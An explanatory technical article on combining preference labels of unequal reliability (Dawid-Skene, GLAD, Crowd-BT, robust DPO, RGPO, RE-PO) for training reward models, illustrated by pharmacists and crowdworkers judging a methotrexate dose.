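|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
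| a | L | L | L | L | S | 80% |
| b | L | L | L | S | L | 80% |
| c | L | L | S | L | L | 80% |
| d | S | S | L | S | S | 20% |
| e | S | S | S | L | S | 20% |
| f | S | S | S | S | L | 20% |
| g | S | S | L | L | L | 60% |

In comparison g, the longer answer contains a wrong dose that all three crowdworkers missed. A majority vote picks it.

The algorithm starts by treating the vote shares as probabilities that the longer answer is better. It then alternates between two steps.

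The maximization step estimates the confusion matrices and the overall frequency of each true answer. The seven probabilities add up to 3.6, so the algorithm counts the longer answer as better in 3.6 comparisons and the shorter one as better in 3.4. Each pharmacist picked the longer answer in a, b and c, whose probabilities add up to 2.4. A pharmacist's estimated rate of picking the longer answer when it is better is therefore 2.4/3.6, or 67 per cent. The corresponding rate for the shorter answer is 2.8/3.4, or 82 per cent. For each crowdworker, the two rates are 67 and 53 per cent.

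The expectation step uses these estimates to recalculate the probability for each comparison. For g, it multiplies the overall frequency of each true answer by the probability of the five votes if that answer were the better one:

$$\text{longer: } 0.51 \times 0.33^2 \times 0.67^3 \approx 0.017$$

$$\text{shorter: } 0.49 \times 0.82^2 \times 0.47^3 \approx 0.034$$

The probability that the longer answer is better for g falls from 60 per cent to 0.017/(0.017 + 0.034), or about 33 per cent. In the second round the pharmacists' rates rise to 83 and 96 per cent, and the probability falls to 8 per cent. It approaches zero with further rounds. The pharmacists' rates end at 100 per cent, while each crowdworker's rate is 67 per cent when the longer answer is better and 50 per cent when the shorter one is.

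The method overturned the majority because the crowdworkers had also made separate mistakes in comparisons a to f, where the others outvoted them, while the pharmacists agreed with each other throughout. Seven comparisons are too few to make perfect scores believable. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", guarantees only that each round fits the votes at least as well as the last, so it can settle on a solution that is not the best one.

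Huang and colleagues apply these two steps to preference labels for language models, with ties as a third label. *RE-PO* uses a similar procedure.

### What later methods add

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the votes. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) trained a classifier while estimating the annotators' reliabilities. Their method adds the classifier's prediction to the weighted sum of the votes, so the prediction can help settle a comparison when annotators disagree. For preference labels, a reward model could serve as the classifier.

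They tested the method with simulated radiologists on 2,115 mammogram regions whose true labels were known from biopsies. With one expert and seven novices, the estimated labels had an AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.872 for majority voting. In a separate comparison, the labels had an AUC of 0.972 when they were learned together with the classifier and 0.921 when they were estimated first.

Results with real radiologists were less impressive. Four radiologists judged 75 breast lesions, and the AUC of the estimated labels was 0.944, against 0.937 for majority voting. The AUC of the resulting classifier improved more, from 0.828 to 0.879, but 75 lesions are too few to draw strong conclusions from either difference. A reward model could also do harm in this role if it has learned the crowdworkers' preference for a confident tone, because it would in effect add another vote for the same mistake.

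In *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues added the difficulty of each item. In their model, which they call GLAD, the probability that annotator $i$ labels item $j$ correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta_j$ is larger for easier items. The log-odds weight is therefore $\alpha_i\beta_j$, and it changes from item to item. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88 per cent of the time on an item with $\beta$ of 1, and 62 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 0.25.

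They tested GLAD on 1,000 simulated images, half of them easy and half hard, with 50 labelers. Every labeler got the easy images right. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95 per cent of the time and bad ones 54 per cent. GLAD got 4.5 per cent of the images wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4 per cent, and majority voting 11.2 per cent. These results fit a ratio of 25 bad labelers for every good one, or about two good labelers among the 50. The paper gives the reverse ratio, but majority voting would then almost never be wrong.

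Easy images explain the gap between GLAD and the older method. Over all the images, a bad labeler is right 77 per cent of the time and a good one 97.5 per cent, so the good labeler's vote gets about three times the weight of the bad one's. On the hard images alone, it should get 18 times the weight. Preference data may well have the same problem. A crowdworker who does well on hundreds of comparisons with an obvious winner can earn a good overall score, but that score is weak evidence of how well they judge answers about doses.

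Whitehill and colleagues also asked 20 Mechanical Turk workers to judge from the muscles around the eyes whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD matched the verdict of two certified experts on 78 per cent of the photographs, and majority voting matched it on 72 per cent, a difference of ten photographs. Answering "not genuine" every time would have matched it on 64 per cent.

Crowd-BT extends the approach to pairwise comparisons. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined annotator reliability with the Bradley-Terry model, so that the method estimates a score for every item as well as a reliability for every annotator. If $\Delta s$ is the difference between two scores, annotator $k$ prefers the first item with probability

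$$q_k\,\sigma(\Delta s) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta s)$$

Annotator $k$ reports the choice that the Bradley-Terry model generates with probability $q_k$, and the opposite choice with probability $1-q_k$. With a score difference of 1.1, an annotator with a $q_k$ of 1 prefers the higher-scoring item 75 per cent of the time, and one with a $q_k$ of 0.9 does so 70 per cent of the time. If $q_k$ is 0.5, the annotator's votes carry no information.

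This approach improves on the earlier methods by using votes on some pairs to help interpret votes on others. If annotators prefer A to B and B to C, a person who prefers C to A looks less reliable even if nobody else compared those two. This works for a fixed list of items that annotators compare repeatedly, or for rankings of several responses to one prompt. It helps little if each response appears in only one comparison.

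In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) avoid that limit by replacing the separate item scores with a single reward model, which can learn from annotators who have no comparisons in common. They also describe reliability differently, using the probability $\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta s)$, where the rationality parameter $\alpha_k$ can be negative for someone who consistently prefers the worse option.

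The two formulas describe different kinds of annotator. Under Crowd-BT, an annotator with $q_k$ of 0.9 gets even the most obvious comparison wrong 10 per cent of the time, like someone who sometimes clicks the wrong button. Under the other formula, errors become rare as the difference grows, which suits an attentive annotator who cannot detect small differences. Neither formula describes a crowdworker who is confidently wrong because the wrong dose looks normal.

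### Why a lone expert can look unreliable

All these methods judge annotators partly or wholly by whether they agree with others. The methods therefore underrate a lone pharmacist when the crowdworkers share an error.

In the earlier example, the pharmacist is right 90 per cent of the time and each of the two crowdworkers is right 65 per cent of the time, now with an error that the crowdworkers share on 20 per cent of comparisons. The pharmacist still agrees with each crowdworker 62 per cent of the time, but the crowdworkers now agree with each other 76 per cent of the time. Solving the same three equations gives an estimated reliability of 67 per cent for the pharmacist and 86 per cent for each crowdworker. The crowdworkers therefore get the larger weights, and they outvote the pharmacist whenever they both disagree with the pharmacist's choice.

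More computing cannot correct this. If the interface shuffles the sides, a pharmacist who really is 67 per cent reliable and two independent crowdworkers who really are 86 per cent reliable would produce each pattern of votes as often as the pharmacist and the two crowdworkers with a shared error, so no method can tell the two situations apart from the votes alone. Adding crowdworkers does not solve the problem either. Against the consensus of a very large crowd with the same shared error, the pharmacist scores 74 per cent and each crowdworker 85.

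Raykar and colleagues motivated their work with a similar case, in which several novices give the same wrong label and outvote one expert. But their simulated novices made mistakes independently, so the strong result for one expert and seven novices does not show that the method works when novices make the same mistakes. They also acknowledge that real radiologists' labels are correlated, for instance because almost all radiologists detect an advanced cancer.

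Modelling difficulty does not help either. In GLAD, a competent annotator's accuracy falls towards 50 per cent on hard items but never below it. If all the crowdworkers choose the wrong dose, the model is likely to classify the comparison as easy, with a known answer, and treat the pharmacist's dissent as a serious error.

Hosseini and colleagues tested their method on four simulated annotators, running each test 200 times. The method always found the right direction for the reward when three annotators were reliable and one tended to prefer the worse option, but never when those numbers were swapped. In the swapped case, it treated the three as reliable, inverted the votes of the one who was right, and learned the reverse of the true reward. The success with three reliable annotators also depended on starting with a reward model that scored everything equally. When the reward model started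 from large random scores, the method found the right direction in only 36 per cent of runs.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weighted annotators by the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of their votes, which measures how closely each person's votes vary with everyone else's. In simulated crowds of 7 to 15 people, this weighting beat majority voting about 90 per cent of the time, though mostly by less than four percentage points. The advantage was greater when people's error rates varied more. Patterns of disagreement can also show that a minority exists among the annotators.

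They also simulated 150 people judging a hopping robot, of whom 110 wanted it to move forward quickly and 40 wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the groups without any information about who wanted what, and the labels they then calculated within each group were almost perfect. But once the robot had learned to do both, the groups stopped disagreeing and the method could no longer tell them apart. Pharmacists who disagree with crowdworkers only about an occasional wrong dose would be hard to find with this method. Even if it found them, the developer would still have to decide whether the minority knows more or just has different tastes. The method also requires every person to label every comparison.

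### Adding outside information

Votes can fit two explanations in simpler settings as well. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) show chatbot users responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and infer how attentive each user is from how often they choose the stronger model's response. A user who chooses it 60 per cent of the time may be fully attentive, if attentive people prefer it at that rate, or may be choosing almost at random, if attentive people always prefer it. Cai and Li suggest finding out which is true with a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. This identifies careless users, but an attentive user can still believe a response that gives the wrong dose.

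Reference comparisons, whose answers are known, serve the same purpose for crowdworkers and experts. Whitehill and colleagues describe fixing the known answers during estimation so the algorithm cannot change them. This may not be enough if known answers make up a small part of the data. In the example with one pharmacist and two crowdworkers, the algorithm estimates the pharmacist's reliability at 67 per cent from the votes alone. Adding 50 reference comparisons to 950 ordinary ones would raise the estimate to only about 68 per cent, because the algorithm would still score the pharmacist against the crowd's mistakes on the other 950. The developer would do better to estimate reliability from the reference comparisons alone and keep it fixed when combining the other votes.

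The developer can also start with a prior belief about each annotator's reliability, based on their credentials. Raykar and colleagues do this with a beta distribution, which works like a record of earlier labels. The developer might treat each new pharmacist as having already labelled 50 comparisons, 45 of them correctly. If the pharmacist then labels 100 comparisons and agrees with the consensus on 67, the estimate is (45 + 67)/150, or 75 per cent. After 1,000 comparisons at the same rate, it is 68 per cent. A prior of ordinary strength therefore only delays the mistake. A much stronger prior would keep the estimate high for careful and careless pharmacists alike.

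Credentials are more useful for annotators who have few labels. A new crowdworker who gets their first four reference comparisons right has a measured accuracy of 100 per cent and therefore an infinite weight. If the developer starts from the pool's average of 65 per cent and treats it as worth 20 labels, the estimated accuracy becomes (13 + 4)/24, or 71 per cent, and the weight becomes 0.89. A pharmacist with the same four correct answers and the prior above would have an estimated accuracy of 91 per cent.

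Reliability estimates remain quite uncertain even with more labels. If a pharmacist gets 45 of 50 reference comparisons right, the 95 per cent interval for accuracy runs from about 82 to 98 per cent. The log-odds weight could then be anywhere from 1.5 to about 4, so the pharmacist's vote might count as much as those of two crowdworkers or six. These weights grow quickly as accuracy nears 100 per cent, so capping them is sensible.

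More detailed models need even more data. With ties as a third label, each annotator's confusion matrix has six free parameters. MultiPref has about 184 labels per annotator on average, which may be too few once the developer divides them by subject.

Dividing the comparisons by subject is still worthwhile. In *Modeling annotator expertise* (2010), Yan proposed a model in which an annotator's reliability varies with the item. A simple version gives each person a separate reliability for each subject. The crowdworkers in the pilot were right on 90 per cent of ordinary comparisons but only 10 per cent of those with a hidden dose error. The developer can't know in advance which comparisons hide an error, but can see which prompts ask about doses. If half of the dosing comparisons contain an error, crowdworkers are right 50 per cent of the time on that subject and should get a weight of zero.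 On everything else they should get 2.20.

This remedy needs reference comparisons in each subject. Estimating reliability on dosing questions from votes alone could bring back the failure that Hosseini and colleagues found, because most annotators may be wrong about dosing. When reference comparisons are scarce, the developer can group prompts into a few broad subjects and pull each person's estimate for a subject towards the average for their annotator group. A pharmacist with three dosing labels would then get roughly the average pharmacist's weight.

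### Keeping the split or taking the majority

Once the developer has several votes on a comparison, they can train the reward model on each vote, on a probability, or on a single winner. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out what a simple classifier loses if it is trained only on the majority's choice.

One problem with majority labels is that they make a reward model poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities don't match the actual frequencies. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer the warmer of two replies, a majority of five will choose it 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 will choose it 85 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on many such pairs should learn a score difference of 0.41 from the individual votes, but 0.77 from the majority labels of five voters and 1.70 from those of 25. Collecting more votes per pair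 therefore makes a model trained on majority labels exaggerate people's preferences more. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the exaggeration grows roughly with the square root of the number of labelers.

Majority labels also discard information. If a classifier trains on every label and its assumptions about the labelers are correct, the variance of its decision boundary is inversely proportional to the number of labels per item. With majority labels, the variance typically falls only with the square root of that number. Going from four labels per item to 16 would cut the variance to a quarter in the first case and to a half in the second. This happens because the outcome of a vote among many people is nearly certain on most items, so only the close votes help locate the boundary.

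Majority voting has an advantage when those assumptions are wrong. If labelers do not choose according to the formula in the loss, a classifier trained on every vote eventually stops improving as each item gets more labels, while one trained on majority labels keeps improving slowly. A developer without a good model of the annotators may therefore do better with majority labels. But this result assumes that every labeler is more likely to be right than wrong on every item, so it gives no reason to trust the majority when labelers share an error, as they may with hidden dosing mistakes.

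Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, each with 39 labels from Mechanical Turk workers. Classifiers trained on all the labels predicted better and were better calibrated. However, the researchers measured error against the workers' own labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the classifiers identified the birds.

In a second dataset, people sorted small images into ten categories, with about 50 labels per image. More than 80 per cent of the images had unanimous labels, and the choice of method made little difference overall. Using all the labels helped on the 441 images where at most 90 per cent of people agreed. For preference data, this suggests reserving extra votes for contested comparisons, although unanimous comparisons also include errors that every annotator missed.

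The researchers then simulated labelers of varying accuracy to compare majority voting with the reliability methods. Dawid and Skene's method and GLAD produced better classifiers than majority voting, even when the classifiers were trained on only the most probable label from each method. Training on the probabilities from those methods worked better still. Training on every individual vote worked best, but the simulated labelers exactly matched the classifier's assumptions, and real annotators may not.

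These probabilities differ from vote shares. For the methotrexate pair, the vote share for the daily dose is 75 per cent, while the weighted calculation with independent errors gives 42 per cent. Vote shares suit questions of taste, such as tone. For the dose, the developer should look up the schedule, because 42 per cent is close to even. If the training software accepts only winners, not probabilities, Raykar and colleagues suggest copying the item, so that a probability of 80 per cent becomes eight copies with one label and two with the other.

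The developer can calculate any of these targets later from the individual votes, but cannot recover the votes from majority labels. Cheng and colleagues prove that the developer cannot even infer how strongly people were divided from majority labels without knowing how many voted and how their choices depend on quality. Chhan and colleagues point out that public preference datasets with several labels per comparison typically omit who gave each label. Without that information, nobody can estimate an annotator's reliability or tell whether a lone dissenting vote came from an expert, such as a pharmacist.

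## Training on labels of unequal reliability

A developer who has the individual votes and an estimate of each annotator's reliability can include that estimate in the training loss. Several formulas do this, but they make different assumptions about why annotators err, and they can favour opposite answers on the same votes.

### Reliability inside the loss

The pharmacist chose the weekly methotrexate answer, and the three crowdworkers chose the daily one. The ordinary loss uses the same formula for all four labels, −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the score of the answer the annotator chose minus the score of the one they rejected.

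A rationality parameter $\alpha_k$ for annotator $k$ changes this to

$$-\log \sigma(\alpha_k\Delta)$$

If an annotator's reliability parameter $\alpha_k$ is zero, their choices carry no information. When the scores of two answers differ by one, an annotator with a parameter of 2.20 picks the higher-scoring answer 90 per cent of the time, and one with a parameter of 0.62 does so 65 per cent of the time. The labels determine only the product of $\alpha_k$ and the score difference Δ, so the developer has to fix the scale, for instance by setting the average parameter to 1.

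The Crowd-BT formula, with $\varepsilon_k = 1-q_k$ as the probability that annotator $k$ flips a label, gives

$$-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon_k)\,\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon_k\,\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

When the model's prediction strongly contradicts a label, the loss levels off near −log $\varepsilon_k$ and the label hardly affects training. This helps when the label is a mistake, but a single pharmacist's correct label also loses its influence if the model has already learned the crowdworkers' wrong answer.

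Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, took another approach to flipped labels. With ℓ(Δ) for the ordinary loss, their corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

A corrected loss subtracts the flipped labels' average contribution, so its expected value equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. Suppose annotators flip 10 per cent of their labels and, in a large set of votes, 75 per cent favour one answer. The true share is (0.75 − 0.10)/0.80, or 81 per cent, and the corrected loss is smallest when the model predicts that share.

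The correction gets noisier as reliability approaches one half. The variance of the loss on one label is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,\Delta^2$$

which is 0.14Δ² at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 2.5Δ² at 35 per cent and 25Δ² at 45 per cent. By Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, the developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as with clean data. That is 1.6 times as many at 10 per cent, 11 times at 35 per cent and 100 times at 45 per cent.

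The correction assumes one known flip rate for all labels. Giving each annotator $k$ a separate flip rate $\varepsilon_k$ keeps the correction right on average, but dividing by $1-2\varepsilon_k$ gives the least reliable labels the most weight. When two answers have equal scores, a label from a crowdworker who is 65 per cent reliable has 2.7 times as much effect on the model as one from a pharmacist who is 90 per cent reliable. Also dividing each annotator's loss by its variance gives the pharmacist's label nearly seven times as much effect as the crowdworker's.

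The simplest option is to multiply the ordinary loss by a weight, such as the log-odds weights of 2.20 for the pharmacist and 0.62 for each crowdworker. The table shows how a model trained with each loss would score the two methotrexate answers if it could fit this one comparison exactly.

| Loss | Pharmacist | Each crowdworker | Score of the weekly answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 1.10 behind |
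| Rationality parameter | 2.20 | 0.62 | 0.11 ahead |
| Flip probability | 10% | 35% | 0.21 behind |
| Corrected loss, own flip rates | 10% | 35% | Behind without limit |
| Weight per label | 2.20 | 0.62 | 0.17 ahead |

The flip formula favours the daily answer because it assumes that even an annotator who makes no mistakes will sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer. That assumption is reasonable for matters of taste, but not for a dose, which has one right answer. The corrected loss has no minimum here because four votes are far too few for the flips to average out. In real training, other comparisons and a limited number of steps limit how far the loss falls.

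Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss on 10,000 pairs of film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier's scores as the true reward and flipped 40 per cent of the labels at random. Reviews generated after training with robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as with ordinary DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO on the noisy labels averaged 0.88. With a separate reward model and PPO, the correction raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94.

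These are favourable conditions, because the flips were random and the researchers knew the rate. *RE-PO* tested robust DPO on a larger model with ordinary preference data, and it did worse than plain DPO, with a length-adjusted win rate of 37.3 per cent against 40.8. Crowdworkers' errors can also be systematic, as when most of them miss a wrong dose. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 10 per cent, the corrected loss then pushes the model towards the crowdworkers' answer harder than the ordinary loss does.

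### One score for a divided group

All these losses fit a single set of scores. That works if the developer knows who gave each label and the annotators share a view of quality, differing only in how noisily they express it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can fail when a developer pools labels from people with different preferences, even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula (also called the Boltzmann model) exactly.

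The proof uses three responses. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of preferring one response to another are $e^{r_1-r_2}$. Going round the three in a circle multiplies the odds to $e^{(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+(r_3-r_1)} = 1$, so

$$P(1\succ2)\,P(2\succ3)\,P(3\succ1) = P(1\succ3)\,P(3\succ2)\,P(2\succ1)$$

Pooling averages the annotators' probabilities, and averages need not satisfy this equation. In the proof's example, one annotator has scores of 1, 2 and 3 and another has scores of 1, 2 and 4. The left side is then 4.78 per cent and the right side is 4.91 per cent, so no single set of scores fits the pooled probabilities. The gap is small because the two annotators nearly agree.

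The error from fitting a single score to pooled labels grows when the two groups disagree. Suppose pharmacists and crowdworkers each supply half the labels. The pharmacists score the daily answer 0 and two weekly answers, one terse and one friendlier, 6 each. The crowdworkers score the daily answer 4, the terse one 0 and the friendlier one 2. In the pooled labels, the terse answer beats the daily one 51 per cent of the time and the friendlier answer beats the terse one 69 per cent of the time. A single score that fits both figures predicts that the friendlier answer beats the daily one 70 per cent of the time, but in the pooled labels it does so only 56 per cent of the time.

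By the theorem, a single model cannot fit some mixtures of annotators, though not necessarily all. If a prompt has only two responses, one score difference can reproduce any split in preferences between them. Problems arise when responses that the network treats as similar appear in several comparisons. For example, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) fits a single-annotator model to two annotators with strong, opposing preferences, and the model matches neither.

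Shirali and colleagues also show that, given enough data from a mixed pool, DPO ranks responses by Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to another one drawn from the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer sampled. In one example, raising the share of a third response from 2 to 4 per cent changes which of the other two ranks higher. Adding anonymous labels does not help, because the developer cannot infer the groups' average reward from them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that pairwise labels alone are not enough to identify types of annotator.

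If the developer knows which group gave each label and every group labels every comparison, a modified DPO loss can learn the average reward, but it uses only the comparisons on which all groups agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any direct loss that learns this average must ignore the other comparisons. A developer who hired pharmacists to catch what crowdworkers miss would then discard the most useful comparisons. Shirali and colleagues suggest instead training a reward model for each group, averaging the scores and relabelling the data. To judge a dose, the developer should use the pharmacists' model alone, since averaging would bring back the crowdworkers' mistake.

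### Separate outputs and spread-out scores

Training a separate model for each group takes a lot of compute, but the models can share most of the network. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) modelled each doctor individually on images of diabetic eye disease, then learned weights, which could vary by image, for averaging the modelled doctors' predictions. This improved diagnosis over the standard ways of combining the doctors' labels and over two competing algorithms.

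For preference labels, the same idea gives each annotator a separate final layer $v_k$ on top of a common network $h$:

$$r_k(x,y)=v_k\cdot h(x,y), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\sigma\left(r_k(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r_k(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\right)$$

A crowdworker's label changes the crowdworker's layer and the shared network, but not the pharmacist's layer. After training, the developer combines the outputs as $\sum_k a_k(x)\,r_k(x,y)$, where $a_k(x)$ is the weight on output $r_k$ for prompt $x$. The pharmacist's output can get nearly all the weight on prompts about doses and little on prompts about tone. With fewer than 200 labels per annotator, as in MultiPref, one output per group is more realistic than one per person. The developer should fit the weights on a reference set, because fitting them to the majority's labels would give more weight to outputs that repeat the majority's mistakes.

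Another option is to keep one output but have it represent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues first measured how ordinary reward models behave on divided comparisons. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority's choice or every label, and tested them on 500 unseen comparisons from each dataset. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner, 1.34 when each response had annotators who strongly preferred it, and 0.86 when most annotators called a tie. Training on every label instead of the majority's choice did not solve the problem of large gaps on divided comparisons.

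Their alternative predicts a mean and a spread for each response's score. For responses A and B, the score difference then follows a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean } \mu_A-\mu_B, \qquad \text{variance } \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where ρ allows for annotators who judge similar responses alike. A difference under 0.5 in size counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training matches the resulting probabilities to the labels that annotators actually gave.

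If the difference between two responses has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula predicts that 90 per cent of annotators will call a tie. If the mean is still zero but the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20 per cent will call a tie and 45 per cent will have a significant preference, half of them in each direction. An ordinary reward model would give each response a 50 per cent chance of being preferred in both cases.

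Zhang and colleagues used AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well the models identified comparisons with significant preferences on both sides.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
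| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On each dataset, the best distributional model's AUC is about 0.16 higher than the best Bradley-Terry model's, with little or no loss of accuracy. An AUC of 0.65 still means that the detector ranks a divided comparison below an undivided one about a third of the time. The detector also can't identify why people disagree. A wide spread could come from a pharmacist objecting to a dose or from two people preferring different lengths, and a dosing error that everyone misses produces no spread.

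### Crowd labels first, expert labels second

A developer can also leave the loss alone and change the order of training. The model first learns from the large crowd dataset, which teaches it to prefer relevant, readable answers, and then from the small expert dataset, which corrects it where the crowd was wrong. For a reward model with parameters θ, the expert stage can include a penalty for moving away from the crowd-trained parameters:

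$$\sum_{\text{expert labels}}\ell(\Delta)+\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{crowd}}\rVert^2$$

If λ is too large, the model keeps the crowd's errors. If it is too small, a few hundred expert labels can overwrite what the model learned correctly from the crowd, and the model may learn the pharmacists' layout preferences along with their knowledge of doses. Reference comparisons held out from both stages can show when to stop.

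With DPO, the choice of reference model also matters. Suppose the crowd stage put the daily answer ahead by 1.1. If the developer keeps the original reference model, the pharmacist's label starts with a gradient weight of 0.75, while a label that agrees with the crowd by the same margin starts with 0.25, so the expert stage concentrates on the crowd's mistakes. If the developer resets the reference to the crowd-trained model, every label starts at 0.5, losing that advantage. Resetting also lets the model drift further from the original model, because the KL penalty applies only to the second stage.

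Staged training requires only a record of which labels came from experts, not estimates of reliability. That makes it an obvious baseline for more elaborate approaches, but neither of the two methods below was compared with it.

### RGPO: infer the labels, then weight them

Reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), which Huang and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, estimates reliability before training. It runs the Dawid-Skene procedure with ties as a third label, assigns each comparison its most probable label, and discards comparisons labeled as ties. Each annotator's reliability $q_j$ is the rate at which they match the inferred label, averaged over the three labels.

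RGPO then measures agreement. It sets aside votes for a tie, adds up the reliabilities on each side, and divides by the total to get shares $P$ and $1-P$. From these it calculates the entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split:

$$H=-P\log_2P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad s=1-H$$

The weight on the DPO loss is

$$\tilde{s}=\tfrac12\left(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\right)$$

with λ set to 1. In the methotrexate example, with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.65, the crowdworkers hold 68 per cent of the total. Agreement $s$ is 0.10 and the weight is 0.55. A unanimous vote gets 0.88 and an even split 0.50, so the formula only mildly favours agreement. It also ignores which side won. If the algorithm accepts the answer of a very reliable pharmacist over five crowdworkers, the crowdworkers' agreement with each other raises the weight on the pharmacist's answer.

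Huang and colleagues added RGPO to DPO and to two related losses, SimPO and IPO. SimPO drops the reference model and adjusts for length, and IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two responses. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on MultiPref's helpfulness labels. Language models judged the trained models' responses on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder ones. The table gives win rates against older GPT-4 models, first without RGPO and then with it. Asterisks mark the gains that the team found statistically significant.

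| Model and loss | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 39.51 → 40.74 | 35.55 → 38.30* | 43.70 → 46.60* |
| Llama, SimPO | 52.64 → 53.34 | 60.45 → 63.29* | 36.10 → 37.60 |
| Llama, IPO | 43.05 → 43.84 | 42.04 → 42.94 | 51.90 → 53.10 |
| Qwen, DPO | 49.73 → 51.17 | 50.82 → 51.95 | 78.20 → 77.10 |
| Qwen, SimPO | 69.07 → 85.36* | 73.09 → 80.05* | 82.80 → 85.20* |
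| Qwen, IPO | 57.88 → 59.05 | 54.56 → 55.82* | 81.30 → 80.90 |

Sixteen of the 18 results improved, seven of them significantly. The other two, Qwen's Arena-Hard scores with DPO and IPO, fell by 1.1 and 0.4 points. On 500 prompts, those losses could easily be due to chance, as could many of the gains.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the inferred labels. With Llama and DPO, training on the inferred labels without the agreement weights gave scores of 40.13 (raw) and 37.48 (length-controlled) on AlpacaEval and 45.40 on Arena-Hard. Using the agreement weights without the inferred labels gave 38.97, 35.77 and 42.50, about the same as plain DPO or slightly worse. Changing λ moved the scores by amounts similar to the gains. The best AlpacaEval scores, 41.85 and 39.08, came with λ at 3, where the weights are nearly equal, ranging only from 0.50 to 0.66.

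RGPO also discards far more data. On MultiPref, it classed 29.03 per cent of comparisons as ties and dropped them, compared with 12.27 per cent for an equal-weight vote. That left 7,424 comparisons instead of 9,177, a cut of 19 per cent, which probably explains why training was also about 19 per cent faster. Some of the improvement may come from removing divided comparisons alone. A filter based on annotators' stated confidence helped less than RGPO, but it removed only 4 per cent of the labels. A fairer test would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, starting with those where the raw votes split most evenly.

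The discarded comparisons may be the ones that matter most for combining expert and crowdworker labels. If opposing votes are common on comparisons that the algorithm classes as ties, it will treat a split between MultiPref's two experts and two crowdworkers as evidence of a tie. It could then discard a comparison in which both experts spotted an error that both crowdworkers missed. Huang and colleagues report a single distribution of reliability for all 227 annotators, with a mean of 0.646, and do not say whether the experts scored higher.

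HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in, treating all the first labels as one person's work, all the second labels as another's, and so on for six positions. Estimated reliability ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, and score patterns differed between positions, so position carries some information. But these differences may partly reflect which comparisons received extra labels, and a developer can't use position to identify which annotators are experts. RGPO improved most of the HelpSteer2 results, but Llama's raw AlpacaEval score with SimPO rose only from 12.31 to 25.60, still below the 31.61 it had before any preference training.

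### RE-PO: update reliability during training

*RE-PO* estimates reliability while the language model trains, so it can use comparisons with only one label. Each annotator starts with a reliability $\eta_k$ of 0.9. For each label, let $p$ be the model's current probability that the chosen response really is better. With DPO, this is σ of the difference between the two implicit rewards. The method combines $p$ with the annotator's reliability to get the probability that the label is correct:

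$$w=\frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k+(1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

It then trains the model on both possible labels, in proportion to that probability:

$$-w\log p-(1-w)\log(1-p)$$

Finally, it moves $\eta_k$ a tenth of the way towards the average $w$ of that annotator's labels in the current batch, and repeats the process with the next batch.

The MultiPref tests used DPO to train two small models, which were evaluated on AlpacaEval with its usual judge and then with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw win rate.

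| Model and judge | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, usual judge | 28.8 / 26.4 | 31.8 / 28.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, usual judge | 36.7 / 39.3 | 41.1 / 44.4 |
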